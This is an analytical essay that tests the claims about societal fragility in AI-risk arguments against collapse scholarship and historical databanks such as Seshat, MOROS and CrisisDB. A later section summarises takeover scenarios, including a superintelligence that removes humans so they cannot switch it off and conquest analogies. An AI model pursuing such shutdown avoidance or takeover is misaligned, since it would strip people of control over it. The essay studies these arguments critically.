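# Testing AI risk claims about the fragility of civilization against quantitative history

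## What collapse means and who studies it

Societal collapse is a rapid, lasting loss of a society's political and economic complexity, often with a loss of population. The usual examples are the palace states of Mycenaean Greece, which fell after about 1200 BC, the western Roman Empire in the fifth century AD, and the Maya cities of the southern lowlands, which failed one after another in the eighth and ninth centuries. For centuries, writers have attributed collapses to causes ranging from moral decay to drought. More recently, some researchers have begun to test these explanations against data from hundreds of societies.

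Research on collapse bears on artificial intelligence because some arguments about AI risk assume that societies break easily. In *Theories and Models*, a survey of explanations of collapse, Sabin Roman (2023) locates the danger more in the fragility of the systems modern society relies on than in the size of any one catastrophe. In *Mapping out collapse research*, Jehn (2023) describes a society as collapsing when a shock exceeds its resilience, which is its ability to absorb a shock and recover or reorganize. Shocks vary in size and resilience rises and falls over the years, so a smaller shock can bring down a society when it is fragile. An AI system, or people misusing one, might then cause a collapse by disrupting finance or the power supply badly enough, even without the ability to destroy a civilization outright. If societies are sturdy, the argument requires a much larger shock, and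 whoever makes it has to explain where that shock would come from.

Jehn's picture also makes history harder to interpret. How long a society lasts depends partly on the size of the shocks that hit it, so survival alone is poor evidence of strength.

### Five kinds of ending

People often use "collapse" for any of five things: the end of a dynasty, the end of a state, a societal crisis, a collapse in the strict sense, or an existential catastrophe.

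A dynasty ends when a ruling family loses power. The state may carry on under new rulers, or conquerors may destroy it and build a replacement that looks much the same. *Nothing Lasts Forever* (Middleton 2012), a review of archaeological writing on collapse, finds examples of both in Chinese, Mesopotamian and Egyptian history. A dynasty can also outlive its state. In *The Collapse of Complex Societies*, the archaeologist Joseph Tainter (1988) recounts how northern invaders sacked the capital of China's Western Zhou kings in 771 BC and central rule broke down. The family moved east and kept its title until 256 BC, as figureheads among warring regional states.

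State termination means the end date that a databank's compilers record for a state, whether it ended through conquest, a change of dynasty, a new constitution or collapse. The end of an empire can be recorded as a termination even if the country at its centre stays intact. Tainter notes that the governments of Spain, France and Britain survived the loss of their overseas empires.

A societal crisis is a period of turmoil, such as a civil war or a wave of revolts, that may or may not end in collapse. A society collapses only if it loses much of its complexity and does not regain it soon.

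An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that extinction alone would be too narrow a definition, because a nuclear war or a pandemic might leave survivors at subsistence level, and advanced technological civilization might never return. The *existential catastrophe* page on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, requires a collapse to be both global and irreversible to qualify. The collapse of Mycenaean Greece met neither condition, although the region lost between 75 and 90 percent of its population on the estimates that Tainter cites.

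### When did Rome end?

In 27 BC Octavian, later known as Augustus, turned the Roman Republic into a monarchy. The textbook chapter *The Roman Empire* describes him as paying lip service to the idea that the Republic survived. A historian who dates states by their constitutions can record this as a state termination, but it was not a collapse, because Rome had already conquered most of its territory and continued to govern it.

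Rome came much closer to collapse in the third century. After the Severan dynasty ended in 235, the empire went through some fifty years of civil war, invasion, plague and economic trouble. According to Seshat, a databank of coded facts about past polities (independent political units of any size), Rome for a time lost control of parts of France, Britain and southern Spain. The emperors Aurelian and Diocletian later regained all of it, so the empire had lost a dynasty and suffered a severe societal crisis but had not collapsed. Seshat's compilers still record the end of one polity, the Principate, and the start of another, the Dominate, because reforms had changed the character of the state by increasing central authority and creating a large bureaucracy. They therefore mark the end of a polity at a time when complexity had, if anything, increased.

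The Roman Empire split permanently in 395. Seshat lists the *Western Roman Empire* as a separate polity from that year, continuous with the Dominate. The west kept losing provinces until its last emperor was deposed in 476. The eastern half, better known as the Byzantine Empire, lasted until the Ottomans took Constantinople in 1453. Cumming and Peterson (2017), in *Unifying Research on Social–Ecological Resilience and Collapse*, remark that discussions of Rome's collapse tend to mean the western empire without saying so.

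| What one counts | Start | End | Length in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western empire as a separate state | 395 | 476 | 81 |
| Principate | 27 BC | 284 | 310 |
| Empire from Augustus to the last western emperor | 27 BC | 476 | 502 |
| Eastern empire as a separate state | 395 | 1453 | 1,058 |
| Empire from Augustus to the fall of Constantinople | 27 BC | 1453 | 1,479 |

Anyone calculating an average lifespan for states first has to choose among these rows, and the longest is about eighteen times the shortest.

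Even the fall of the western Roman Empire in 476 leaves room for argument about what ended. The empire broke up as a political unit, but Middleton points out that its new rulers took over part of Roman civilization, which kept changing in regions that still interacted with one another.

### How scholars define collapse

Many later writers start from Tainter's definition, that a society has collapsed when it displays "a rapid, significant loss of an established ...". He measures complexity by inequality in access to resources and by the variety of roles that people fill. A kingdom with tax collectors, priests and professional potters is more complex than a village where everyone farms. Archaeologists can hope to detect a loss of complexity through evidence of fewer specialists, less trade and an end to monumental building. Tainter's definition is separate from his explanation of why complexity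 falls, which is a theory of diminishing returns.

In Tainter's definition of collapse, "established" means that the society had held its level of complexity, or been climbing toward it, for more than one or two generations. He therefore excludes the Carolingian Empire, Charlemagne's short-lived realm, as a failed attempt at empire building. "Rapid" means within a few decades, and "significant" means a substantial loss of political structure. He calls a slower or milder loss decline. These tests are not strict, since Tainter's prime example of collapse is Rome, and the western empire took 81 years to go from the division of 395 to its last emperor, which is long for "a few decades".

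Other scholars define collapse differently. Jared Diamond, whose 2005 book *Collapse* brought the subject to a wide public, counts a drastic fall in either population or complexity, so long as it covers a considerable area and lasts. According to Middleton, the archaeologist George Cowgill is stricter and would not call it a collapse when an empire splits into independent states, each of which may be as complex as before.

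Cumming and Peterson, who study ecosystems as well as societies, leave complexity out of their definition because it is so often impossible to measure. They set four criteria for collapse. The system must lose its identity, meaning the key actors, components and interactions by which an observer recognizes it. It must do so fast, which for societies typically means in under 25 years. The losses must be substantial, and the consequences must last longer than a generation. The time limit could exclude some famous cases. The lowland Maya of Guatemala lost over 90 percent of their population between about 790 and 890, four times the limit, according to figures that Cumming and Peterson take from Diamond.

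Steel, Belotti and colleagues (2024), in *A Dynamic Collapse Concept for Climate Change*, think that these definitions describe the wrong thing, because simplification can save a society. Their best example comes from Tainter himself, who holds that the Byzantine Empire avoided collapse in the seventh century by cutting its government down while the economy reorganized around self-sufficient manors. On his own definition, that looks like a collapse. He could reply that the drop was too small to count as a lower level of complexity, but he never says what a level is. Cumming and Peterson's criteria have a similar problem. If the world replaced fossil fuels with renewable energy by 2050, oil companies and pipelines would vanish within about 25 years, with large losses for their owners and little chance of reversal, so the criteria would classify the change as a collapse of the energy system.

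Steel, Belotti and colleagues propose to define collapse as a pervasive, hard-to-reverse loss of basic functions that leaves a society unable to meet its population's basic needs. This definition explains why anyone should fear collapse, but it is harder to apply to the distant past. Whether the Maya collapsed would depend on whether people starved or moved somewhere better, which is hard to tell from an empty city.

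A sensible definition of collapse for comparing many societies combines Tainter's loss of complexity, for which databanks have at least rough measures, with Cumming and Peterson's condition that the loss must last. Under this definition, a change of rulers alone is not a collapse, however bloody it was.

Loose definitions of collapse are harmful because they make it look common. Steel, Giang and Mintz-Woo, in *What is societal collapse and why does it matter?*, observe that if every flattened hierarchy counts as a collapse, so does the break-up of the colonial empires in the mid-twentieth century, which most people would celebrate. Tainter's list runs from Rome to the Kachin of highland Burma, whose communities alternate between ranked and egalitarian organization. With so broad a definition, he can fairly call collapse a recurrent feature of human societies.

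His pages on Mesopotamia show how a count of collapses can mislead. In the millennium or so after the Third Dynasty of Ur fell, around 2000 BC, southern Mesopotamia lost 40 percent of its settlements and 77 percent of its settled area. Hammurabi's empire shrank within decades of his death, and the Hittites later ended his dynasty, but Babylon itself survived. In a tally of fallen empires, each of these cases counts as one collapse. Someone arguing that civilization is fragile can then cite the whole tally, mild cases included, to show that collapse is common, and describe only the severe cases, such as ruined cities in the jungle, to show what collapse is like.

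### Three research traditions

Cliodynamics is the study of history with mathematical models that researchers test on data from many societies. Its best-known proponent is Peter Turchin. Researchers typically specify how things like population, wages and unrest should affect one another, work out what pattern would follow, and look for that pattern in as many cases as possible. Daniel Hoyer, who works in the same tradition, attributes the failures of earlier schools to their reliance on case studies and small, biased samples. Large samples require databanks, which include Seshat; CrisisDB, a Seshat dataset on the consequences of past societal crises; and MOROS (Mortality of States), which lists when states began and ended. Jehn reports that critics find the models too simple and too dependent on whatever is easy to measure.

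Many archaeologists and historians instead stress resilience and continuity. They often see adaptation where older accounts saw failure, as in migration, new ways of getting food or the end of monument building. They also distinguish the state from the civilization around it, since Maya states fell while Maya people and much of their culture survived. Middleton (2017), in *Introducing Collapse*, recalls hearing a BBC newsreader announce that a moderate drought explained the Maya collapse, then finding that the research behind the story described a complex process lasting two centuries. Sharratt (2023), who reviewed work on the aftermath of collapse in the Americas, agrees that the evidence refutes tales of apocalypse and disappearance, but thinks that too much emphasis on continuity hides the variety and innovation that followed collapses. Jehn regards much of the disagreement as semantic,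 because both sides usually accept that a society lost complexity but differ over whether the loss was quick, large and permanent enough to be called collapse.

Existential risk research asks what past failures imply for humanity's future. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord (2020) sorts existential catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilization survives but is locked into a terrible form. Writers in this field often use "collapse" for larger events than archaeologists do. The EA Forum's *civilizational collapse* page reserves the term for a drastic loss of population or complexity across essentially the entire world. When an archaeologist and an existential risk researcher disagree about how often civilizations collapse, they may be thinking of events on different scales, such as a regional collapse and a global one.

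Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, apply these distinctions to AI. One chain of events they describe begins when a hazardous process involving AI has serious effects in the world. The process spreads despite attempts to stop it and grows into a civilization-scale catastrophe, after which humanity fails to preserve or rebuild what it needs. They insist that each step requires its own evidence. They also describe a route without a collapse, in which people gradually hand over authority and permanently lose the means to take it back, perhaps while staying prosperous. Past collapses can inform the later steps of the first chain, where a disruption spreads and a society either recovers or does not, but other evidence is needed to judge whether AI would set off such a disruption.

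## Writing the AI risk argument as a historical claim

An argument that AI could bring down a society usually combines a premise about AI with a premise about societies. The first might be that AI will put millions of graduates out of work, and the second that countries with many unemployed graduates have revolutions. Historical evidence can test only the second, whose truth doesn't depend on whether AI exists.

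Writers often leave the premise about societies unstated. The easiest way to find it is to cross out every mention of AI and see what still has to be true. For example, the argument that recommendation algorithms will cause a civil war by destroying trust between citizens assumes that citizens who stop trusting each other end up fighting. To test this assumption, a researcher has to decide which societies it covers, what outcome it predicts, and how soon. "Societies that lose trust eventually fall" is untestable because every state falls eventually. A researcher could instead test whether states where trust drops sharply have a civil war within twenty years more often than states where it holds steady. The comparison is necessary because a list of distrustful states that fell proves very little on its own.

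Writers need to be most careful about which kind of ending they mean, because they can start with the fall of dynasties and draw a conclusion about the end of civilization while calling both "collapse".

### Six claims about societies

Most historical premises in arguments about AI are versions of six claims. One involves the hazard rate, the chance that a state ends in a given year if it has lasted until then.

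| Claim | What it asserts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Lifespan | States last a typical length of time | Durations vary widely and do not cluster |
| Ageing | Older states are weaker | The hazard rate stays flat or falls as states grow older |
| Pressure | Inequality and surplus elites cause breakdown | Societies with both break down no more often than others |
| Crisis-outcome | Crises usually end in collapse | Most crises end in reform, new rulers or recovery |
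| Erosion | Repeated small shocks lower resilience | Societies handle a shock as well, or better, after several earlier ones |
| Irreversibility | Collapse is permanent or global | Complexity returns, or other regions carry on |

People often confuse the lifespan claim with the ageing claim, and quoting an average makes this easy to do. Suppose every state had a 0.4 percent chance of ending each year, whatever its age. States would then last 250 years on average, but only about 6 percent would end between the ages of 230 and 270, and a 250-year-old state would be no more likely to end in the next year than a new one. An average of 250 years is therefore no evidence for either claim. The lifespan claim requires endings to cluster around some age, which can happen only if the hazard rate climbs steeply as states approach that age. The ageing claim is weaker, since the hazard rate could rise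 slowly over many centuries without producing a typical age at which states end.

An existential catastrophe must be both permanent and global, and the irreversibility claim needs separate evidence for each. Sienicki and Sienicki note that survivors could recover without rebuilding today's institutions or technologies, so long as they kept or regained the capacity for a viable human future. By that standard, an empire that never came back is not an example of irreversible collapse if its people's descendants built something else.

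### The 250-year empire

A six-part series of posts on LessWrong, a discussion forum where many AI safety researchers write, contains the most openly historical version of the argument. Its opening post reasons roughly as follows:

1. Empires last about 250 years, give or take 20, because the social cohesion that built them slowly decays.
2. The United States turned 250 in 2026 and shows signs of a late stage, such as celebrities in high office.
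3. Social media companies use AI to hold people's attention, which spreads divisive issues, and AI-written scams and spam teach people to distrust each other. Cohesion therefore falls faster.
4. Societies that lose their cohesion collapse.
5. So if developers do not fix these systems, the United States or large parts of Western civilization have a 31 percent chance of collapse by 2033 and a 92 percent chance by 2070, even if nobody builds human-level AI.

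The author credits the first premise to Ibn Khaldun, the fourteenth-century North African historian. Ibn Khaldun did write about the decay of group solidarity, but he gave dynasties about 120 years. The 250-year figure comes from John Glubb, a British general writing in the 1970s. The mistake barely affects the argument, because the author says the number matters less than the cohesion behind it. The argument could drop the lifespan claim and keep the ageing claim (cohesion decays with time) and the erosion claim (many small harms from AI wear it down further).

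Those two claims are in tension, though, because if the United States is near the end of its natural term, much of the 31 percent would apply even without AI. The opening post gives no matching probability for a world in which developers do fix their systems, so a reader cannot tell how much of the danger the author attributes to AI.

The definition of collapse is a bigger problem. The author counts hyperinflation, a civil war, or a fall in life expectancy to below 65 as collapse, but each can happen without a lasting loss of complexity. In Germany, the price of a loaf of bread rose from about 160 marks at the end of 1922 to 200 billion marks in late 1923, and the German state survived. The post also cites the pound, which lost 90 percent of its value between 1950 and 1982 as the British Empire came to an end, but Britain itself did not collapse. It also connects Diocletian's price controls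 of 301 with the fall of Rome, although the western empire outlasted them by more than 170 years.

The author puts the chance of high inflation, given a collapse, at over 95 percent. Even if that is right, a forecast needs the chance of collapse given high inflation. That chance could be very low, since many countries have had high inflation without collapsing.

The series' argument does not depend on the irreversibility claim. Its author distinguishes the fall of nations from the end of humanity, and worries about the first partly because a broken civilization would be worse at preventing the second.

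### Small harms and a trigger

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, aims at the larger conclusion. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a decisive hypothesis, in which a superintelligent system causes one abrupt catastrophe, with an accumulative hypothesis, in which many lesser harms add up. The accumulative argument has this structure:

1. AI systems cause many separate disruptions, for example through manipulation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and job losses.
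2. The disruptions interact, and each makes it harder for society to correct the next.
3. Once society is fragile enough, a modest trigger sets off failures that spread from one system to another.
4. Society cannot recover from the resulting collapse.
5. So AI could cause an existential catastrophe without any single AI system being capable of one.

She illustrates it with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent control over 70 percent of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power across three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and people who have lived for years with faked videos and targeted propaganda cannot agree on what is happening. Governments, busy with their own emergencies, fail to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

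The second premise, the erosion claim, has to mean that disruptions damage a society faster than its institutions can repair it. Suppose a society suffers four disruptions a year and each removes one unit of resilience. It never weakens if its institutions can rebuild five units a year, but if they can rebuild only three, it loses a unit every year until a small shock is enough to topple it. A long list of AI harms therefore doesn't show erosion unless the damage outpaces repair. Kasirzadeh makes the stronger claim that repair slows as damage mounts, so one bad decade could move a society from the first situation to the second. If so, states that have just been through several shocks should cope worse with the next one than states that have not.

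Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like this one contain only feedback that makes things worse. He points out that people resist new technologies, citing the English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812 and the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, though he concedes that their direct impact was often short-lived. His objection slightly overstates the problem with Kasirzadeh's paper, because her diagram of the accumulative path includes partial recoveries. She also describes citizens resisting surveillance and governments responding with more of it. But Jedlička is right that the argument depends on repair and resistance failing, which can only be assumed in a scenario.

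Almost all of Kasirzadeh's evidence about societies comes from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a network affect one another. She cites research on power grids (including the 2003 blackouts in North America and Europe), automated trading, and climate tipping points. She cites nothing by Tainter, Turchin, Diamond or Luke Kemp, who all write about the collapse of past societies. She discusses past collapses only in response to the objection that none of them led to extinction or to a collapse from which humanity could not recover. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than any earlier one, and gives the example of COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere.

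This reply supports only half of the irreversibility claim, because COVID-19 shows that a shock can become global but not that the damage would be permanent. Supply chains and economies recovered from the pandemic. Connections also let help arrive, which is why a city that loses its harvest no longer has to starve. Kasirzadeh does accept the past as a fair test, since she calls for simulations of the accumulative hypothesis and says researchers should validate their models with historical data as well as experiments.

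*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) extends the idea to smaller harms from everyday conversations with chatbots, where influence might build up through repetition, and uses social media as the precedent. The paper presents its scenario as an illustration rather than as evidence. It also stops well short of predicting collapse, so it doesn't depend on any of the six claims. An argument has to prove one of them only when it moves from claiming that something harms people to claiming that it will bring down society.

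### Jobless professionals and civil war

Timothy Heath, a defence researcher at RAND, a policy research organization, makes a narrower argument in Small Wars Journal's *Could Artificial General Intelligence Adoption Start a Civil War in America?* (2025). Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that is at least as capable as people across most intellectual work. Heath argues:

1. States often break down when ordinary people's living standards stagnate and far more people want elite positions than can have them.
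2. The United States already has both problems.
3. AGI would put large numbers of lawyers, programmers, analysts and other professionals out of work.
4. Some of them would become "counter-elites", with the skills and connections to lead an angry public against the government.
5. So the adoption of AGI could start a civil war or a revolution.

Heath takes his first premise, the pressure claim, from structural-demographic theory, which Turchin and the political scientist Jack Goldstone developed. He leaves out the theory's third component, a weak treasury. Even a successful test of the full theory would therefore not quite confirm his premise, because states with frustrated elites but sound finances might do much better.

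Heath reports that about 75 percent of past societies in this predicament suffered "some sort of political collapse, such as civil war or revolution". Civil wars and revolutions are themselves societal crises, so the figure, if it is right, shows that societies under pressure usually have a crisis. It does not establish the crisis-outcome claim, that crises usually end in collapse. France, for example, had a revolution in 1789 and came out of it with a more centralized state. In a 2025 essay, *How Do Societies End "End Times"?*, Turchin himself treats the outcome of a crisis as more open than the approach to it. He compares a society on its way into crisis to a ball rolling down a narrow valley, hard to stop or deflect. The valley opens out at the crisis itself. Some paths from there lead to utter collapse and others avoid a revolution or civil war altogether, though he thinks most pass through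 a long period of disintegration.

Heath needs the crisis-outcome claim only when he goes beyond predicting a civil war, which would be terrible in itself, and writes that AI could drive fragile countries into "crisis or collapse".

Versions of this argument are now common in the press. Lichtenberg (2026), in *42% of America's recent college grads are working jobs that don’t need a degree*, presents that figure alongside youth protests from Kathmandu to Paris and relays the idea that elite overproduction is a final stage before upheaval. The commentator Dylan Ratigan (2026), in *The Young Jobs Abyss Is the Biggest Risk We Face*, fears that armies and extremists will recruit young people whom AI has shut out of their first jobs. He has better evidence about AI than Heath had. He cites Stanford researchers who found no widespread job losses, but did find that employment among workers aged 22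 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19 percent below where it would have been had it kept pace with employment among less exposed workers of the same age. The gap came mainly from reduced hiring.

This supports a mild form of Heath's third premise. It gives weaker support to his fourth, because beginners who were never hired do not yet have the contacts in government and the army that he thinks make displaced elites dangerous. Showing that surplus graduates cause revolutions would require comparing societies that had many of them with societies that did not, since employment figures cannot establish this.

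### Losing the power to respond

*Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe* (Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) argues that people may fail to stop a growing danger because some threats destroy the means of stopping them. Criminals taking over a city intimidate witnesses and bribe the police, which makes the next crime easier. HIV attacks the immune system that would otherwise fight it. A cult cuts its members off from the friends who might talk them into leaving. A threat can weaken a group's ability to understand the problem, act on it, or cooperate, and the group passes a point of no return, typically long before the final disaster.

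They conclude from this that most existential risks, including most from AI, would probably take the form of such a spiral. They argue briefly that humanity is more likely to destroy itself than to die from an asteroid. Because humanity now has a good deal of control over its surroundings, they reason, a disaster nobody wanted would mean it had lost that control, and a gradual loss is easier to imagine than a sudden one. They acknowledge that their argument is not tight.

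The essay's argument depends on a version of the erosion claim in which one continuing threat takes the place of many small shocks. It offers no evidence from past states, and nearly all its examples are failures. It does not mention that most immune systems defeat most infections, or that many cities have driven out organized crime. A collection of failures can show that failing systems often go through a spiral, but a forecast depends on how often a spiral ends in failure, which these examples cannot show.

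The essay offers a reason to believe in irreversibility. Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt note that a group past the point of no return may still recover with outside help. Past states had neighbours who could trade with them, take in their refugees or conquer and reorganize them. A civilization that covers the whole world has no neighbours, so a spiral that engulfed all of it would have to end without outside help. For the same reason, regional recoveries are weak evidence about a global collapse.

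| Text | Claims it needs | Claims it also uses | Support for those claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| The LessWrong series | Ageing, erosion | Lifespan | Past empires and hyperinflations |
| Kasirzadeh | Erosion, irreversibility | None | Systems analysis, COVID-19 |
| Small Wars Journal | Pressure | Crisis-outcome | Past revolutions and civil wars |
| Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt | Erosion, irreversibility | None | Analogies with disease, crime and cults |

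The LessWrong author and Heath cite past societies as evidence, so they lose that evidence if a claim fails its test. Kasirzadeh and the two essayists argue from how complex systems behave in general. A failed test should still worry them, because a truth about complex systems in general ought to hold for the Roman Empire as well as for a power grid. They could reply that modern society is a different kind of system, so the historical record doesn't count against their argument, but then they could no longer use that record as support.

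### Arguments that do not need a fragile society

Many of the best-known arguments about AI risk need none of the six claims. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized a thought experiment in which a superintelligent system with the goal of making paperclips gets rid of humans so that they cannot switch it off. The outcome does not depend on how long states last or how crises end, because a capable enough system would defeat a young, equal and well-governed society as well as an old and divided one.

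The dispute over such arguments is mostly about how much power AI will gain. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales concludes that AI could disempower people in various ways, but that the most radical forms would require AI to become extremely powerful, and he calls the case for expecting that speculative. Proof that states do not age, or that most crises end in recovery, would have no bearing on how much power AI will gain.

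Writers on AI takeover use history mainly as analogy. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay written with extensive help from AI, compares a superintelligence to small forces that conquered large societies, such as Pizarro's few hundred Spaniards in Peru and the few thousand Normans and allies who won at Hastings in 1066. These cases illustrate how a small group with an advantage in planning and organization can win, but the argument doesn't depend on them.

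Some of the cases also suggest that fragility matters, perhaps without the author intending it. Pizarro arrived during a civil war, when disease had already weakened the population. The Manchus took Beijing in 1644 after rebels had captured the city and the Ming emperor had killed himself. If conquerors tend to succeed against societies already in crisis, the capability an AI would need for a takeover depends partly on the condition of the society it faces. Evidence that societies are sturdy would then imply that a takeover requires more capability, though it could not rule out a system that has enough.

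The gradual handover of authority that Sienicki and Sienicki describe does not depend on a fragile society either. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that as AI replaces human labour and thinking, people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, because voting and consumer choice stop working as controls. Their argument has a different historical premise. David Duvenaud, a co-author, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that liberal democracy is an aberration that arose because states needed educated, free citizens to compete economically and militarily. A historian could test that by checking whether rulers extended rights when they needed soldiers and skilled workers and withdrew them when the need passed, but not by using data on the lifespans of empires.

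### "Humanity has always recovered"

The opposite mistake is to argue that AI must be safe because humanity has survived every disaster so far. Part of the problem is that showing societies are sturdy refutes only the arguments for danger that assume they are fragile, and the paperclip story doesn't assume that.

The record of survival is also weaker evidence than it looks. Only a surviving species can examine its own record, so the record would show no extinction however large the risk had been. This is an extreme case of survivorship bias, the distortion caused when failed cases drop out of the data. The recorded recoveries were also all regional.

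A milder version of this argument concerns jobs. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank, told Fortune (2026) that technological improvement is how people get "new and better jobs and opportunities". The economist Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate, replies in the same article that the losses have already begun: American companies announced 1.2 million layoffs in 2025, more than 50,000 of them directly related to AI. That is about 4 percent of the total, which is weak evidence against Thierer. The better objection concerns why the past pattern held. When machines took over farm work, employers still needed people for other work, and workers could move into it. If AI learns to do that other work too, the reason for the earlier recoveries disappears, and the number of past recoveries is no longer good evidence that another will follow.

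## Choosing a databank and checking how it was coded

To test any of the six claims, a researcher needs facts about many societies in a form suited to statistics. The compilers of a historical databank turn books, excavation reports and specialists' knowledge into a table. They decide which societies to include, what to ask about each one, who looks up the answers, and what to record when specialists disagree or nobody knows. Any of these decisions can create a pattern in the data that never existed in the past, so it helps to learn how the compilers worked before running a test.

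### Seshat

Seshat covers a sample of the world's societies. *The Equinox2020 Seshat Data Release* (Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues, 2020) describes how the compilers divided the world into ten regions and at first picked three small areas in each: one where centralized societies arose early, one where they arose late, and one in between. For Europe these are Latium (the land around Rome), Iceland and the Paris Basin. The compilers then list the polities that held each area over the centuries and collect data on the whole of each polity. For example, the list for Upper Egypt includes the Persian Empire, which ruled there from 525 to 405 BC. Choosing places first avoids selecting societies because they fell, a common fault in books about collapse.

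Seshat's compilers sample each area once per century, so they leave out any polity that held it only between two century marks. A polity that lasted 50 years has about an even chance of being included. The compilers also split long-lived polities into phases, usually of no more than three centuries. Seshat's "Early Qing" entry, for example, ends in 1796, although the Qing dynasty ruled China until 1912. Together these rules remove many short durations and nearly all the long ones. Anyone who mistook the entries for whole states would find that most states last between one and three centuries, and might take this as support for the lifespan claim.

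Next, the compilers define variables. Specialists meet and break a society's complexity down into questions with a number or a yes-or-no answer, instead of having someone rate it from 0 to 10. For example, they ask how many people lived in the largest settlement or whether the polity had full-time judges. Research assistants try the questions on a few societies, and the team revises them. The assistants then search the literature and enter answers, take the unclear ones to specialists on that society, and ask the specialists to review the rest. Each record contains the coded answer, a paragraph explaining it, and references.

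Coders can record uncertainty and disagreement. Specialists disagree about whether Memphis, the largest city of Old Kingdom Egypt, had 30,000 or 50,000 people, so the record includes both numbers. If a society smelted iron in one period and again two periods later, coders can mark the period in between as "inferred present" without direct evidence. An assistant who finds nothing writes "suspected unknown", and only a specialist may change that to "unknown".

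For questions about collapse, one of the most useful variables describes how a polity relates to the one before it. Seshat's *Variable Hierarchy* has codes for continuity, absorption by another polity, secession, and the replacement of more than half of the elite or of the whole population by newcomers. When a rebellion replaces the elite from within, coders usually write "continuity". The variable has no code for collapse, so a researcher looking for collapses has to compare other variables, such as population and levels of administration, before and after the change.

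Seshat's Equinox 2020 release contains 47,400 records on 374 polities and 136 variables, a carefully checked part of a databank that then held nearly 400,000 records. *The Polaris2025 Seshat Data Release* (François, Chalstrey and colleagues) describes a successor built on Equinox, along with a new database and a mapping portal. The mapping data, called Cliopatria, cover over 1,800 political entities, but Seshat warns that their borders and durations are often uncertain. Seshat's *Data* page lists Polaris-2026 as the newest release. Equinox remains available so that others can repeat older studies, but Seshat updated its religion variables in October 2021, so two researchers who cite "Equinox-2020" may have used different data.

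### MOROS

MOROS is better suited to testing the lifespan and ageing claims, because its compilers set out to record when states began and ended. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp 2024) defines a state as a set of central institutions that extract resources from a population in a bounded territory and impose rules on it. Kemp and a colleague merged three surveys of empires by the political scientist Rein Taagepera, a four-volume encyclopedia of empires, the Correlates of War Project (which covers states since 1815) and Seshat. They removed duplicates and added 22 states, mostly Chinese dynasties and Korean kingdoms, from specialist works. The dataset lists more than 440 states between 3100 BC and 2021, with the earliest and latest credible dates where sources differ. Because some entries come from Seshat, a result that holds in both Seshat and MOROS has not passed two independent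 tests.

Kemp applied four criteria for statehood:

- The polity had an apparatus formally capable of imposing rules.
- Its institutions could work without relying on the ruler's charisma.
- It ruled continuously over territory beyond a single city.
- Experts broadly agreed that it was a state.

The second criterion could exclude a realm that fell apart when its founder died, which would make young states look sturdier than they were.

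He left out 30 polities because it was unclear whether they were states or because experts could not date them to within a few decades. They include the Maya, Rapa Nui (Easter Island), the Indus Valley civilization, Minoan Crete and the Moche of Peru. Several of these are common examples in books about collapse. A conquest is usually easier to date than a slow abandonment, so the dating rule probably removes more collapses than conquests.

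The end dates that remain in MOROS do not distinguish collapse from a change of ruling elite, as Kemp acknowledges. A date may mark the failure of all a society's institutions, a new form of government (as when Rome changed from republic to empire), or a coup that put a new dynasty on the throne. Kemp has marked the changes of dynasty in China caused by internal warlords or coups, but the dataset has no general code for what an ending involved. Seshat's coders treat Rome's change from republic to empire as continuity, so it counts as an ending in MOROS but not in Seshat.

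This makes any "collapse rate" taken from MOROS unreliable. Suppose 100 states have all ended, and their lifespans add up to 20,000 years. On average, a state had a 0.5 percent chance of ending each year. If that chance stays constant, a state has a 39 percent chance of ending within a century. Calling this the chance of collapse would make civilization seem fragile. But if half of the 100 endings were collapses, the chance of collapse within a century is 22 percent, and if only ten were, it is 5 percent. Choosing between these figures requires going back to the histories of the individual states.

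### CrisisDB

Each entry in CrisisDB is a crisis, which a state may well survive. An abstract on Peter Turchin's website, under *Historical Databases and Quantitative History*, describes the database as a collection of 168 crises that historians suggested, from prehistory to post-industrial times. The live version has 169. For each crisis, coders mark each of 21 consequences as present, absent, inferred present, inferred absent or suspected unknown. Most of the consequences are damage or upheaval, such as civil war, an epidemic, the loss of the capital or the killing of a ruler. Others could be reforms, such as a new constitution or wider voting rights.

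The "collapse" field in the raw data is easy to misread. The Seshat website labels it "population collapse". In the tenth century AD, the Zapotec state of Monte Albán in southern Mexico gave way to 15 to 20 smaller polities that often fought one another, and its capital was largely empty by the end. This is a good candidate for collapse on Tainter's definition, but the coders marked "collapse" as absent because the valley's population kept growing.

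Gaps in the records can also distort measures of severity. Among Seshat's crisis records, the fall of Tiwanaku, an Andean state, between about 1000 and 1150 has "suspected unknown" for 15 of the 21 consequences. Of the six that the coders could judge, three were present or inferred present, so the true total could be anywhere from 3 to 18. For the end of China's Western Han dynasty in AD 9, the coders judged all 21 consequences, and three were present. A researcher who measures severity by counting consequences will rate the two crises as equal, although people abandoned Tiwanaku's capital and its largest colony, while Western Han China kept its capital and, according to the coders, lost no population.

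Gaps in the data can also create false relationships between consequences. In the first four CrisisDB records with a population collapse (Cahokia, Tiwanaku, the Hohokam and the Classic Maya), the coders marked civil war as absent once and as suspected unknown three times. Anyone who counts the three unknowns as absences will conclude that population collapses tend to happen without civil war.

CrisisDB contains only crises, so it suits the crisis-outcome claim. Testing the pressure claim requires comparing these cases with societies that came under similar strain but had no crisis, and data on those societies has to come from another source.

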